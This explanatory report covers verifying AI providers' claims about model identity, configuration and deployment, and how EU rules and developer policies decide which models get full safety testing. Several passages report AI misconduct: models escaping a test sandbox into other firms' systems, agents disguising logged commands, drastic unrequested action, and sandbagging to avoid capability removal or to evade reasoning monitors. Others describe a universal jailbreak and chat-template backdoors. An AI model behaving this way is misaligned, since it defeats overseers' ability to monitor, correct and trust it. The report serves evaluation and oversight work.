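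Lu and colleagues isolated the effect of this change by analysing the same evidence in two ways. When they compared honest services running Qwen3.5-27B against only the model's default configuration, they falsely accused 68.6% of them. When they allowed all nine configurations, the figure fell to 1.4%. Quadrupling the evidence raised the average false-accusation rate for open models from 23.7% to 37.0% when only the default was allowed, but the average never exceeded 3.9% when every configuration was allowed.

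CertClaim combines several kinds of evidence, including how the agent approaches a programming task and how it answers separate test questions. A single configuration of the genuine model must match all the evidence, because a substitute could otherwise match the model's working habits in one configuration and its choice of words in another. In one trial, Lu and colleagues served a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B in a permitted configuration. They detected it in every audit under this rule, but in only two-thirds of audits when each kind of evidence could match a different configuration.

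Lu and colleagues ran 18 experiments with eight named models. They called a test valid in an experiment if its results were compatible with a false-accusation rate of 5% or less. CertClaim was valid in all 18, the MMD test in one and AgentProv in none. The rank test could run in only 13 experiments and was valid in none of them. This definition is lenient, since CertClaim counted as valid even in an experiment where its observed rate was 7.1%.

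Two studies disagree about how often AgentProv raises false alarms. Wang and colleagues found none when they compared each of 36 models with itself, but Lu and colleagues found that AgentProv wrongly flagged 20% of honest services even in the default configuration. Lu and colleagues suspect that its cutoff doesn't allow for normal variation between sessions. They also wrote their own version of AgentProv from the published description, which could explain part of the difference. They changed the reasoning mode and the sampling settings, whereas Wang and colleagues varied only the system prompt.

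Tool choices can still be useful evidence. When Lu and colleagues compared them with the choices made by every permitted configuration of Qwen3.5-27B, they distinguished all the substitutes from honest services. The same approach worked less well for several other models. CertClaim's weak point was merged models, made by averaging the named model's weights with those of a close relative. It missed most of the mildest merges of Devstral with its predecessor.

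Researchers disagree about whether a quantised copy counts as the same model. Gao and colleagues accept 16-bit precision but not lower. Lu and colleagues accept official 8-bit versions but count a 4-bit version from the same developer as a substitute. Mei and colleagues treat 4-bit copies of Qwen as honest configurations. A service running a 4-bit copy could therefore pass one test and fail another, even if both tests work as intended. An evaluator should decide which configurations the model's name covers before collecting any answers.

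### Limits of testing from outside

All of these tests need a trusted source of answers. For a model with downloadable weights, the evaluator can run a copy. For a closed model, the usual reference is the developer's own API. Miao and colleagues first collect 5,000 answers from the official service. Auditing a reseller then takes 250 short answers and costs $0.003 to $0.048. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models from a reseller with the same models on OpenAI's own API, and all nine matched.

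Using the developer's official API as the reference doesn't help an evaluator who doubts the developer. Comparing the API's current output with an earlier sample could reveal a change, but not which version is the named model. The rank test and API-TAIL can't use this kind of API because they need the model's probabilities for every possible token, which it doesn't provide.

The provider may also recognise an audit and send those requests to the genuine model. A request to pick a random number 50 times is easy to notice. In a simulation with Qwen3.5-27B, Lu and colleagues let the genuine model answer half of CertClaim's separate test questions. The detection rate for a 4-bit copy fell to 15%, but most other substitutes still failed because of how they did the programming tasks.

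The programming tasks can also reveal an audit. Given ten leaked audits, a simple text classifier recognised at least 99.6% of audits with invented tasks, but at most 1.1% of audits that used real problems from the same software projects as ordinary customers' requests. Drawing prompts from normal traffic is therefore a practical defence against detection. Fresh prompts also help against imitation. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's tool choices, and it passed on the tasks used in training but failed on new ones.

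A failed test doesn't identify the model that the service is running, but an evaluator can estimate it using a method from Miao and colleagues, which checks which known model best explains the answers. In simulations with 16 models, the method identified the substitute 99.9% of the time from ten answers to each of five questions. But it can only choose among models that the evaluator has already sampled, and it assumes that the service hasn't changed the models' settings.

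A match applies only to the requests in the audit. The provider can switch models afterwards, so the evaluator has to repeat the check for as long as the result matters.

### Stronger evidence

An evaluator can test the claim most directly by holding the model's weights. A cryptographic hash turns a file into a short code, and changing even one weight produces a different code. The evaluator computes the hash of the weights file, compares it with the one the developer published, and runs the tests on that file, so the results apply to those exact weights. The hash doesn't cover the system prompt, the sampling settings or the surrounding software, which the evaluator must record separately. Converting the file to another format also changes the hash, even when the model behaves the same.

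A hash that the provider computes on its own machine and sends to the evaluator is another declared value, because the provider could hash one file and serve another.

Hardware attestation can help an evaluator test a claim of model identity. Some processors have a protected area that the machine's owner can't secretly alter. When software starts there, the processor records the software's hash and signs the record with a key that the chip's manufacturer certifies. The evaluator sends a random number for the processor to include in the signature, so the provider can't reuse an old record. If the attested software also hashes the weights as it loads them, the signed record can show which weights file is in use.

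The record covers a particular answer only if the evaluator's connection ends inside the protected area. Otherwise, the provider could attest one machine and answer from another. The evaluator also has to trust the chip's design and inspect the attested software, since a flaw in either could invalidate the record. Attestation of the evaluator's session doesn't show that other customers reach the same kind of machine. They would have to check their own sessions.

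Outsiders can't add attestation to a service. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that this kind of evidence requires access to the provider's systems for each request, which may conflict with privacy or trade secrets. As a compromise, they propose that the provider register its models with an auditor in advance. The auditor trains a small add-on for each model that makes it favour a secret set of words in the reasoning summary, the short explanation some services show beside an answer. Later, the auditor can check the claim with only the summary and the secret key. But if the provider generates summaries separately, a genuine summary could accompany an answer from another model.

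A provider could also supply a mathematical proof that it computed an answer with particular weights. This wouldn't require trust in the hardware, but it can be slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to produce a proof for one prediction by a small image model. Methods that need less computation exist for language models, but they also require the provider's cooperation.

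| Evidence | What a pass supports | Main cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | The sampled answers fit the named model | Often under $1 per audit, plus a trusted reference | Working research tools, with false alarms when settings differ |
| Secret words in summaries | The summary came from a registered model | Training an add-on for each model | Research prototype |
| Hash of weights the evaluator holds | The evaluator tested that exact file | Access to the weights and hardware to run them | Routine for open models |
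| Hardware attestation | Approved software and weights handled the session | Changes to the provider's systems and a software review | Hardware is on sale, but outside evaluators usually can't get this evidence |
| Mathematical proof | Particular weights produced the answer | Heavy computation by the provider | Research, too slow for large models in its strict form |

A hash and a statistical test work well together. The hash establishes which model the evaluator tested, but not what the public service runs. An evaluator who holds the weights can also use them as the trusted reference for API-TAIL or the rank test. This would let the evaluator check a closed model's official API against a reference other than the API itself, provided the developer agrees to share the weights.

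## What changes when the tested party sets the configuration and describes the deployment?

Even with verified weights, a model's scores can vary widely depending on how it is run. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a test of mobile app development in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 tasks in one agent harness, OpenCode, and 12% in another, Cursor. That is one task against six, so chance may explain part of the gap, and the two harnesses may have used different amounts of computing. On CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce published research, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness built for the benchmark and 6.7% in a general-purpose one. In a controlled comparison on 169 programming tasks, one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72.

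The configuration is how the model is set up to run: how randomly it chooses words, how the software lays out its input, how much text it can take in, how long it reasons, which tools it has and how many tokens it may use. The deployment context is the situation in which people use the system, including who they are, whether they use an app or a developer interface, which safeguards are on, and whether anyone is defending the networks the system might attack. An evaluator can usually set and record the configuration. A description of the deployment context is a claim about conditions outside the test, and the evaluator needs it to decide which configuration to test.

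### Settings that arrive with the model

A downloaded model comes with files of recommended settings, and the software that runs it often applies them automatically. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models, takes its default sampling settings from a file called `generation_config.json` if the model's repository contains one (vLLM, *OpenAI Compatible Server*).

These defaults can undo a setting the evaluator chose. One default, top-k, limits each choice to the *k* most likely tokens. Suppose the file sets top-k to 1 and the evaluator sets only the temperature, to 1, to see how much the answers vary. The model still picks the most likely token every time, so the answers hardly vary, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the model is very consistent. An operator can make vLLM ignore the file by starting the server with `--generation-config vllm`.

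The same file can have different effects in different software. An older example, vLLM's *Offline Inference With Default Generation Config*, runs a model without a server and ignores the file unless the operator asks for it. Furiosa's *SamplingParams class* describes another serving program, which reads six settings from the file, including a cap on answer length. If that cap is too low, a model that reasons at length may run out of tokens before it answers, and the evaluator will record a failure. When an evaluator runs Furiosa's software without its server and supplies any sampling settings, the program ignores the file, so changing the temperature also discards the other five recommended values.

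Two more settings come from the model itself. According to Red Hat's *All server arguments*, which covers vLLM, the server takes the maximum context length from the model's configuration file unless the operator sets one. If the file understates the length, the evaluator can't test longer inputs. The server also runs models stored at 32-bit precision at 16 bits by default, so an evaluator who wants full precision has to request it.

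The chat template, the standard text around each message, comes from the model's tokenizer configuration. LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source tool, applies the template only if the evaluator requests it (LM Evaluation Harness, *Entry points*). Tests often begin with a few solved examples, which form one continuous text with the question when no template is applied. Applying the template makes the examples earlier turns of a conversation, and the harness drops the space it normally puts before an answer (LM Evaluation Harness, *Chat Templates*). A template is also a program that runs on every request, so anyone who alters it and redistributes the model can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, as Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*.

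The provider's choice of interface can also rule out some tests. For multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. It supports these tests only on interfaces that continue a piece of text, so it can't run them if the provider offers only a chat interface, whatever the provider declares about the model.

| Setting | Usual source | What it can change |
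|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top-k and similar | `generation_config.json` | How much answers vary |
| Cap on answer length | The same file, in some software | Whether long answers finish |
| Chat template | Tokenizer configuration | Layout of the question and examples |
| Context length | Model configuration | Which long inputs the server accepts |
| Numerical precision | Format of the stored weights | Small details of the answers |

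The settings used in an evaluation can come from the evaluator's command, the test's defaults, the server or the model's files. LM Evaluation Harness' *Evaluation config* gives the evaluator's generation settings priority over the test's defaults, but any setting missing from the request falls back to the server's value. Evaluators should record the values the server used, because their command may omit settings that affected the result.

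The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists faulty chat templates, quantisation and bugs in serving software among the reasons a model may perform below its real ability. It recommends a small trial run to check whether the scores are broadly consistent with those published by the developer or others. This is a good way to find accidental faults, but it won't reveal a problem if the published scores came from the same poor settings. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the settings until the scores match the developer's is also no longer measuring independently.

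### How much do the agent harness and budget matter?

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI describes testing GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. The model did better when its agent harness used compaction, which preserves important information as a long session outgrows the context. An evaluator using a harness without compaction would have underestimated the model.

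The token budget also had a large effect. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit on its cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should report such a score as a lower bound for that harness and budget, not as the model's maximum capability. A developer that persuades an evaluator to treat 10 million tokens as a realistic budget therefore lowers the measured danger, even if unintentionally.

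The average cost of a success can be more informative than the success rate. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds independently with probability *p*, that average is *c*/*p*. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts at $20 each looks weak on a chart, but an attacker who can keep trying will pay an average of about $400 per successful attack. The calculation works best for tasks like hacking, where the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked.

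The results of safeguard tests depend on how well equipped the simulated attacker is. Experts at the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past its safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests in the test. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the pattern in place over many turns. A test with simple prompts could have made the safeguards look stronger. OpenAI supplied the malicious requests, so the result directly covers only the misuse OpenAI chose to include.

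### A hundredfold drop in a harmful tendency

The configuration can affect a model's behaviour even more than it affects the model's skill. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, which measures how well models exploit software flaws, broke out of their isolated environment and into other companies' systems. The test didn't include the safeguards and system prompts of OpenAI's products. OpenAI later built an evaluation of how often models try to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs in the production ChatGPT harness with its system prompt.

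In the technical report published alongside it, OpenAI (2026) calls these experiments preliminary and attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the Codex harness in another. The baseline used the lighter, more generic kind of system prompt that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models, whereas the Codex prompts encourage a model to stay within bounds. Because OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. Gertler and colleagues add that this is a developer's own result from a single evaluation, so it doesn't establish how much production software improves safety in general.

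Even so, a difference of this size could determine what an evaluator finds. Suppose a model attacks outside systems in 20% of runs under the research prompt and 0.2% in the product. In 100 runs of each, an evaluator would expect about 20 attacks under the research prompt but would have an 82% chance of seeing none in the product. Both tests would be accurate, but an evaluator who tested only the product could easily report that the tendency was absent.

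The product result is relevant to people who use ChatGPT. It is much less relevant to customers who write their own prompts, or to the developer's own staff when they run a model without the product around it, which is how the July incident happened. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects to OpenAI's description of production safeguards as reducing misalignment, because the safeguards may only control its symptoms. If the model still has the tendency and the software is holding it back, anyone who deploys the model differently needs a new test.

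### Developer interface or consumer product?

Suppose an outside group asks a chatbot how and where to vote, and finds that many of its answers are wrong. The developer replies that some safeguards may have been inactive, because the group tested the developer interface instead of the consumer app.

This objection is reasonable in principle, because voters would normally use the app, which can have instructions, search tools and safeguards that the developer interface lacks. But if the missing safeguards caused the errors, the chatbot should do clearly better in the app, so comparable results there would count against the developer's explanation. The best check would be to ask the same questions through both interfaces on the same days and record the search setting and model version each time. The version matters because the interface can determine which model answers, as with Claude Fable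 5's fallback.

An evaluator can avoid much of this dispute by asking the developer, before the test, which interface its customers use and which safeguards are active there. The developer then can't choose its explanation after seeing the score. The evaluator should still test the developer interface if other companies build products on it, since those companies' customers may not get the safeguards.

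OpenAI now asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, so that tests include the interface people are likely to use. This makes sense for measuring capabilities, because testing a model through a bare interface can understate what it can do in a product. It is less clearly right for measuring harmful tendencies, which the product's instructions may suppress. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for these tendencies and says that the effect of harnesses such as Codex on them needs more research.

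### Whose settings should the evaluator use?

Developers often train a model to work with a particular agent harness, and they know which prompts and tools suit it. An evaluator who refuses their advice may therefore underestimate the model, but accepting it lets the tested party choose the conditions of its own test.

The international network recommends always using the same scoring rules for every model. Whether the conditions for producing answers should also be the same depends on the purpose of the evaluation. They should be the same when the question is how models respond to a particular prompt, but they can differ when the question is what each model can do. As the network points out, a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what it could do with a better one. The guidance covers automated tests of models but not tests of safeguards, and it leaves the special difficulties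 of testing agents to other documents, although the choice of harness matters most in those tests.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction. To compare systems, it recommends a fixed budget and either one shared harness or a small set of harnesses that the evaluator picks in advance. To estimate what a system can do, it recommends the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably use. METR, an independent evaluator, takes the fixed approach when it estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. When it moved to new evaluation software and a larger set of tasks, it retested models so that the new scores would be comparable with each other.

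Fixed settings can still favor some systems. OpenAI suggests its own Codex software as a possible shared harness for coding agents, but a model trained to work in Codex may have an advantage there over one trained for Claude Code. The evaluator's software can also contain errors that affect some systems more than others. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function left the correct solution in the database. When Chen's harness scored each session again, it counted that solution as the agent's work. Correcting the error in 4,320 sessions reduced the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent ranked first.

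A third option is to test each system under both the fixed and the recommended settings, publish both scores, and treat the higher one as the estimate of capability:

| Settings | What the score is good for | What the developer can influence |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every system | Comparing systems | Little, unless it trained its model for that setup |
| The developer's recommendation | What a customer who follows the advice will get | Every setting it recommends |
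| Both, taking the higher score | What the system is able to do | It can raise the estimate, but can't pull it below the fixed score |

The method in the last row works well for testing dangerous capabilities. A developer that wants a low score gains nothing by recommending poor settings, because the evaluator still has the fixed result. When a high score is needed to pass, as in a test of medical knowledge, the developer has the opposite incentive. It could recommend a token budget so large that no customer would pay for it, so passing should depend on the settings customers will actually get. When testing for a harmful tendency, the evaluator should use the worst result among the configurations people can use.

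Taking the higher of two scores also introduces a bias, because luck helps decide which one is higher. If two configurations are equally good and each score has an independent random error with standard deviation *σ*, the higher score exceeds the true value by *σ*/√π (about 0.56*σ*) on average. On a test of 100 questions where the true accuracy is 50%, *σ* is 5 percentage points and the bias is 2.8 points. If a developer tries ten equally good configurations on tests of this size and recommends the one with the highest score, the bias is about 7.7 points. The bias is smaller when all the configurations answer the same questions, because their errors are then partly shared.

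The network's guidance removes this bias by using separate questions for choosing the settings and for measuring the result. As a starting point, it suggests looking closely at two to five questions, adjusting the settings on 70% to 80% of the total, and keeping the rest for the final score. The same precaution works for a developer's recommended settings, as long as the developer hasn't seen the final questions. The evaluator should also keep a list of the settings it tried and rejected, so readers can judge whether the final choice was fair.

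### Checking a described deployment against real use

A developer might tell an evaluator that customers use its agent to edit documents, that the agent has no internet access, and that a person approves every change. To check these claims, the evaluator needs evidence about the running system and what its users do.

Gertler and colleagues propose recording five things about the agent harness: what the developer released, which parts of it may change, the configuration when a session starts, any important changes during the session, and the configuration and outcome at the end. An auditor can then compare the developer's declaration, the system's logs and outside observations. If the declaration lists no internet access but a network monitor detects outgoing connections, the declaration is wrong or out of date.

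Independent observation is essential because an agent may be able to change its own records. An agent that can turn off the approval step could also leave that change out of the log. Gertler and colleagues cite an outside investigation of the July incident, which found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, so the record differed from what they ran. The disguised parts were small. The logging software should therefore write to a place the agent can't alter, although that alone doesn't guarantee that it records every change.

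The evaluator can check the simulated users by comparing test sessions with real ones. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, did this for Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools for the model under test. They showed the tested model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time, but in coding scenarios Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it only 9% of the time.

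The researchers then put each model inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code or Codex, with that product's system prompt and tool descriptions. The figure rose to 21% for Sonnet 4.6. For the four other models, it started at 2% or less and reached only 2% or 3%. Copying the product's software made the tests more realistic, but most of the models could still easily recognise them as tests.

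In a separate experiment on a broader set of scenarios, the researchers had the auditing model revise each of its actions to look more like real use. Scores for worrying behaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour in the original audits was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when a scenario combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to. That combination never occurred in the more realistic audits. An unrealistic description of a deployment can therefore make a model look either worse or better.

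The comparison depends on how well the real transcripts represent the deployment. Ahlqvist and colleagues used 20 from a public collection of chats and 20 Claude Code sessions from research fellows, and neither set represents a particular company's customers. To check a developer's description, an evaluator needs a random sample of sessions from the deployment itself. If the developer picks the sessions, the evaluator has to trust that selection as well as the description. The evaluator could instead choose session numbers at random and have the developer remove private details before handing the sessions over.

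A moderate sample can disprove a false description of common use. Suppose the developer says that 5% of sessions involve running code, and the evaluator finds code running in 30 of 200 random sessions, or 15%. The standard error is about 2.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Rare uses are harder to rule out. If none of 300 sessions involves an attempt to break into a computer, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 sessions in every million.

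The evaluator can also open an ordinary customer account and repeat some of the test there, without telling the developer which account it is. This shows whether customers get the tools, safeguards and limits that the developer described. It also makes it harder for the developer to treat the test differently from ordinary use, as Volkswagen did with software that detected emissions tests. The account should have the same subscription and region as the customers in question, because both can affect which features are on.

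## Who decides whether a model needs the full safety tests?

A full set of safety tests takes weeks of expert work, so developers and regulators usually reserve it for the most capable models. They sort models into capability tiers, such as "frontier model", which determine how thoroughly a developer must test. Developers can skip whole categories of tests for a model in a low tier, and they usually assign their own models' tiers.

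### GPT-4.1's missing system card

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson said that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", so it wouldn't get a separate system card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). But GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, especially in programming.

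Researchers accused OpenAI of lowering its transparency standards, according to the May 2025 TechCrunch article *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project argued that the performance improvements made a safety report more important, because a more sophisticated model can pose greater risks.

OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 handled no new kinds of input or output, gave people no new way to use it and was no more intelligent than o3, the company's strongest reasoning model at the time. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the safety considerations were substantial but different from those of frontier models. He also said GPT-4.1 did as well as the older GPT-4o on the company's standard safety evaluations, so the missing report doesn't mean OpenAI ran no tests.

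The comparison with o3 is a good argument about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released o3, with a system card, two days after GPT-4.1. OpenAI reported that its internal Safety Advisory Group had found o3 to be below the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3 in all three areas, it was probably below the threshold too.

But a weaker model can still be easier to misuse. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, according to CyberScoop. This was one company's test, and its result conflicts with OpenAI's statement that the two models performed equally well. A system card showing what OpenAI tested and how could have helped readers find out why the results differed. A tier based only on intelligence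 gives developers no reason to publish that information.

### What counts as training compute?

The EU's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" as one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or one that the European Commission designates as equivalent. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

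The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform on numbers. Three rules determine who makes the decision:

- The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it.
- The provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject the argument.
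- The Commission can designate a model that nobody has notified, or one below the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it considers factors such as test results, the size of the model and the number of users.

These rules still applied in December 2026. The latest amendments, in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July. The law firm Cooley lists Articles 51 to 56, which cover general-purpose models, as unaffected. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August.

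A developer can estimate the compute for a training run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to adjust its weights. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10^25, just above it. The two models might be nearly identical in ability, but the second starts out in the top tier and the first doesn't.

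The decision about what to count can matter as much as the number of tokens. Under the Act's recitals, which explain how to read its rules, the total includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. Suppose a 200-billion-parameter model wrote 2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. Writing each token takes only the two operations per parameter needed for prediction, so this adds 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^23 operations. Suppose the developer then used reinforcement learning, in which the new model writes 500 billion tokens of attempted answers and is trained on them. At eight operations per parameter, two to write each token and six to train on it, this adds another 4 × 10^23 operations.

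| What the developer counts | Total operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Main run and synthetic data | 9.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Main run, synthetic data and reinforcement learning | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |

A developer that reported only the main run would understate the total by 12% and fall below the threshold. This could easily be an honest mistake, for example if a different team had produced the synthetic data.

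Compute estimates can also be too high. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so only those belong in the formula. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, counting the full trillion would overstate the compute tenfold.

The Commission can't calculate these totals from the finished model without the developer's records of the number of tokens and training runs. It can demand those records and fine a provider that supplies misleading information. Its power to designate models is a second safeguard, since a model with a low declared total can still perform well in tests.

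Compute is also an imperfect measure of capability. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for these models assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (a web copy of part of the Code). They want the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability and let providers contest the presumption quickly.

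The Act has a separate "high-risk" class for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring and education, and it gives their providers more discretion. A provider can decide that its system is exempt because, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons, and it can't exempt a system that profiles people. The Commission proposed to stop requiring providers to register exempt systems in an EU database, but Parliament and the member states refused, as Cooley explains. Registration at least gives the authorities a list of the systems that providers have exempted. The main duties for high-risk systems of this kind now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.

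### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A provider in the top tier can still avoid some of the tests for a new model by comparing it with an older one. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, a new model that passes the comparison counts as "similarly safe or safer". The provider makes a separate comparison for each systemic risk, so a model could qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

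An older model must meet three conditions to serve as the reference model. First, it must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, in which case the AI Office must have the report. Second, the provider must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes if the provider developed it. Third, there must be no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

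A model from before July 2025 can therefore serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment. GPT-4.1 could qualify even though it has no system card, unless OpenAI had good reason to consider its risks unacceptable. This concession matters less as models improve, because it applies only to new models that are no stronger than an old one.

To compare the new model with the reference model, the provider first checks that the new model doesn't create a materially different way for harm to happen. It then runs quick benchmarks of general ability and of the abilities relevant to the risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference on any benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error, although the provider can disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk. The provider must also not know of any other difference, such as weaker safeguards,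 that could materially increase the risk.

The size of the margin affects which models qualify. Suppose each model takes three benchmarks of 200 questions, its true accuracy is about 70% on each, and the measurement errors are independent. The difference between two scores on a benchmark then has a standard error of about 4.6 points. With no margin, a new model exactly as capable as the old one would score no higher than the old one on every benchmark only about one time in eight. With a margin of 5 points, it would qualify 64% of the time, but a model whose true accuracy was 5 points higher would also qualify about one time in eight. The Code doesn't set a number, but it requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors and missing information.

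**Dropping duties.** The provider must still run its own evaluations and write a report for the AI Office, but it can drop several other duties:

| Duty | Usual rule | For a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Required, unless the provider can't find a qualified evaluator | Not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required |
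| Updated report every six months | Required for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the report | Required if needed to reduce risks | Not required |

The last row comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Losing the outside evaluation matters most, because outside evaluators are the people best placed to find a mistake in the provider's own comparison, and that comparison is the reason they are not brought in.

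The provider must explain in its report how both models meet the conditions and why it used no outside evaluator. It must also include all relevant test results, describe how it ran the tests, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. This evidence is much better than an unexplained label, but the office is mostly checking tests that the provider chose and ran.

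If the reference model loses its safe status, for example because someone discovers a serious risk, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the duties it skipped. The new model can stay on the market in the meantime if the provider still judges its risks acceptable.

A chain of comparisons could also let risk grow gradually. If each new model became the reference for the next, five gains of 2 points, each small enough to disregard, would add up to 10 points. The Code describes the skipped duties as parts of the full assessment, which suggests that a model excused from them can't become a reference, but it doesn't explicitly forbid using one. The AI Office can prevent this gradual increase by requiring every reference model to be fully assessed.

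### How developers decide which models to test

Before the Code existed, developers had their own rules for choosing which models to test. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, adopted in April 2025, covers any release with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous-capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. Its examples include every frontier model planned for release and minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. OpenAI can discover an unexpected gain only by testing the update, so the rule depends on a first round of tests that takes little work and includes models that seem unimportant. OpenAI automates these tests and studies a model more closely only if it scores high enough.

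Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a new model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. This meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months' worth of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it judged that the model met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4. The policy therefore required no further testing, but Anthropic ran automated tests anyway and published the results.

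Each new model is compared with the last fully assessed model, which prevents a developer from avoiding the full tests by splitting a large increase in compute into smaller updates. Suppose two updates in a row each increase effective compute 2.5-fold. Neither reaches the fourfold trigger when compared with its immediate predecessor, but the second is a 6.25-fold increase over the last fully assessed model and needs the full tests.

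In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Companies use different triggers, so the same upgrade could require full tests at one company but not at another. Developers also revise these policies often, so an evaluator needs to know which version applied when a model came out.

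The Code of Practice also requires providers to run lighter tests at points they define in advance, for example after a certain amount of training or when a model gets new tools, and to investigate further if the results are worrying. Providers justify these points in a document they send to the AI Office. A test point set in advance is harder to adjust for convenience than a decision made just before a launch, but the provider still chooses the point and decides whether a model has reached it.

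### What if a model underperforms on purpose?

All these triggers rely at least partly on test scores, and a low score shows only that the model didn't succeed in that test. The developer may have used a poor setup or too small a token budget. The model may also have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. This would make a capable model appear to belong in a lower tier.

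Models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, without special training. In experiments that Apollo Research published in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a document saying that a high arithmetic score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Its accuracy was 34%, compared with 99% when the document gave it a reason to do well. Because Apollo had planted the document, the result doesn't show how often models sandbag in ordinary tests.

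Reading a model's reasoning can help catch sandbagging. In *LLMs Can Covertly Sandbag on Capability Evaluations Against Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025) told models to underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge while a second model monitored their reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the models did underperform, they escaped detection 16% to 36% of the time. A monitor is therefore useful, but a model it doesn't flag may still be sandbagging.

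Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter trial in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Reading the answers didn't work because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Methods that examine a model's internal activity were more promising but could also flag models that weren't sandbagging.

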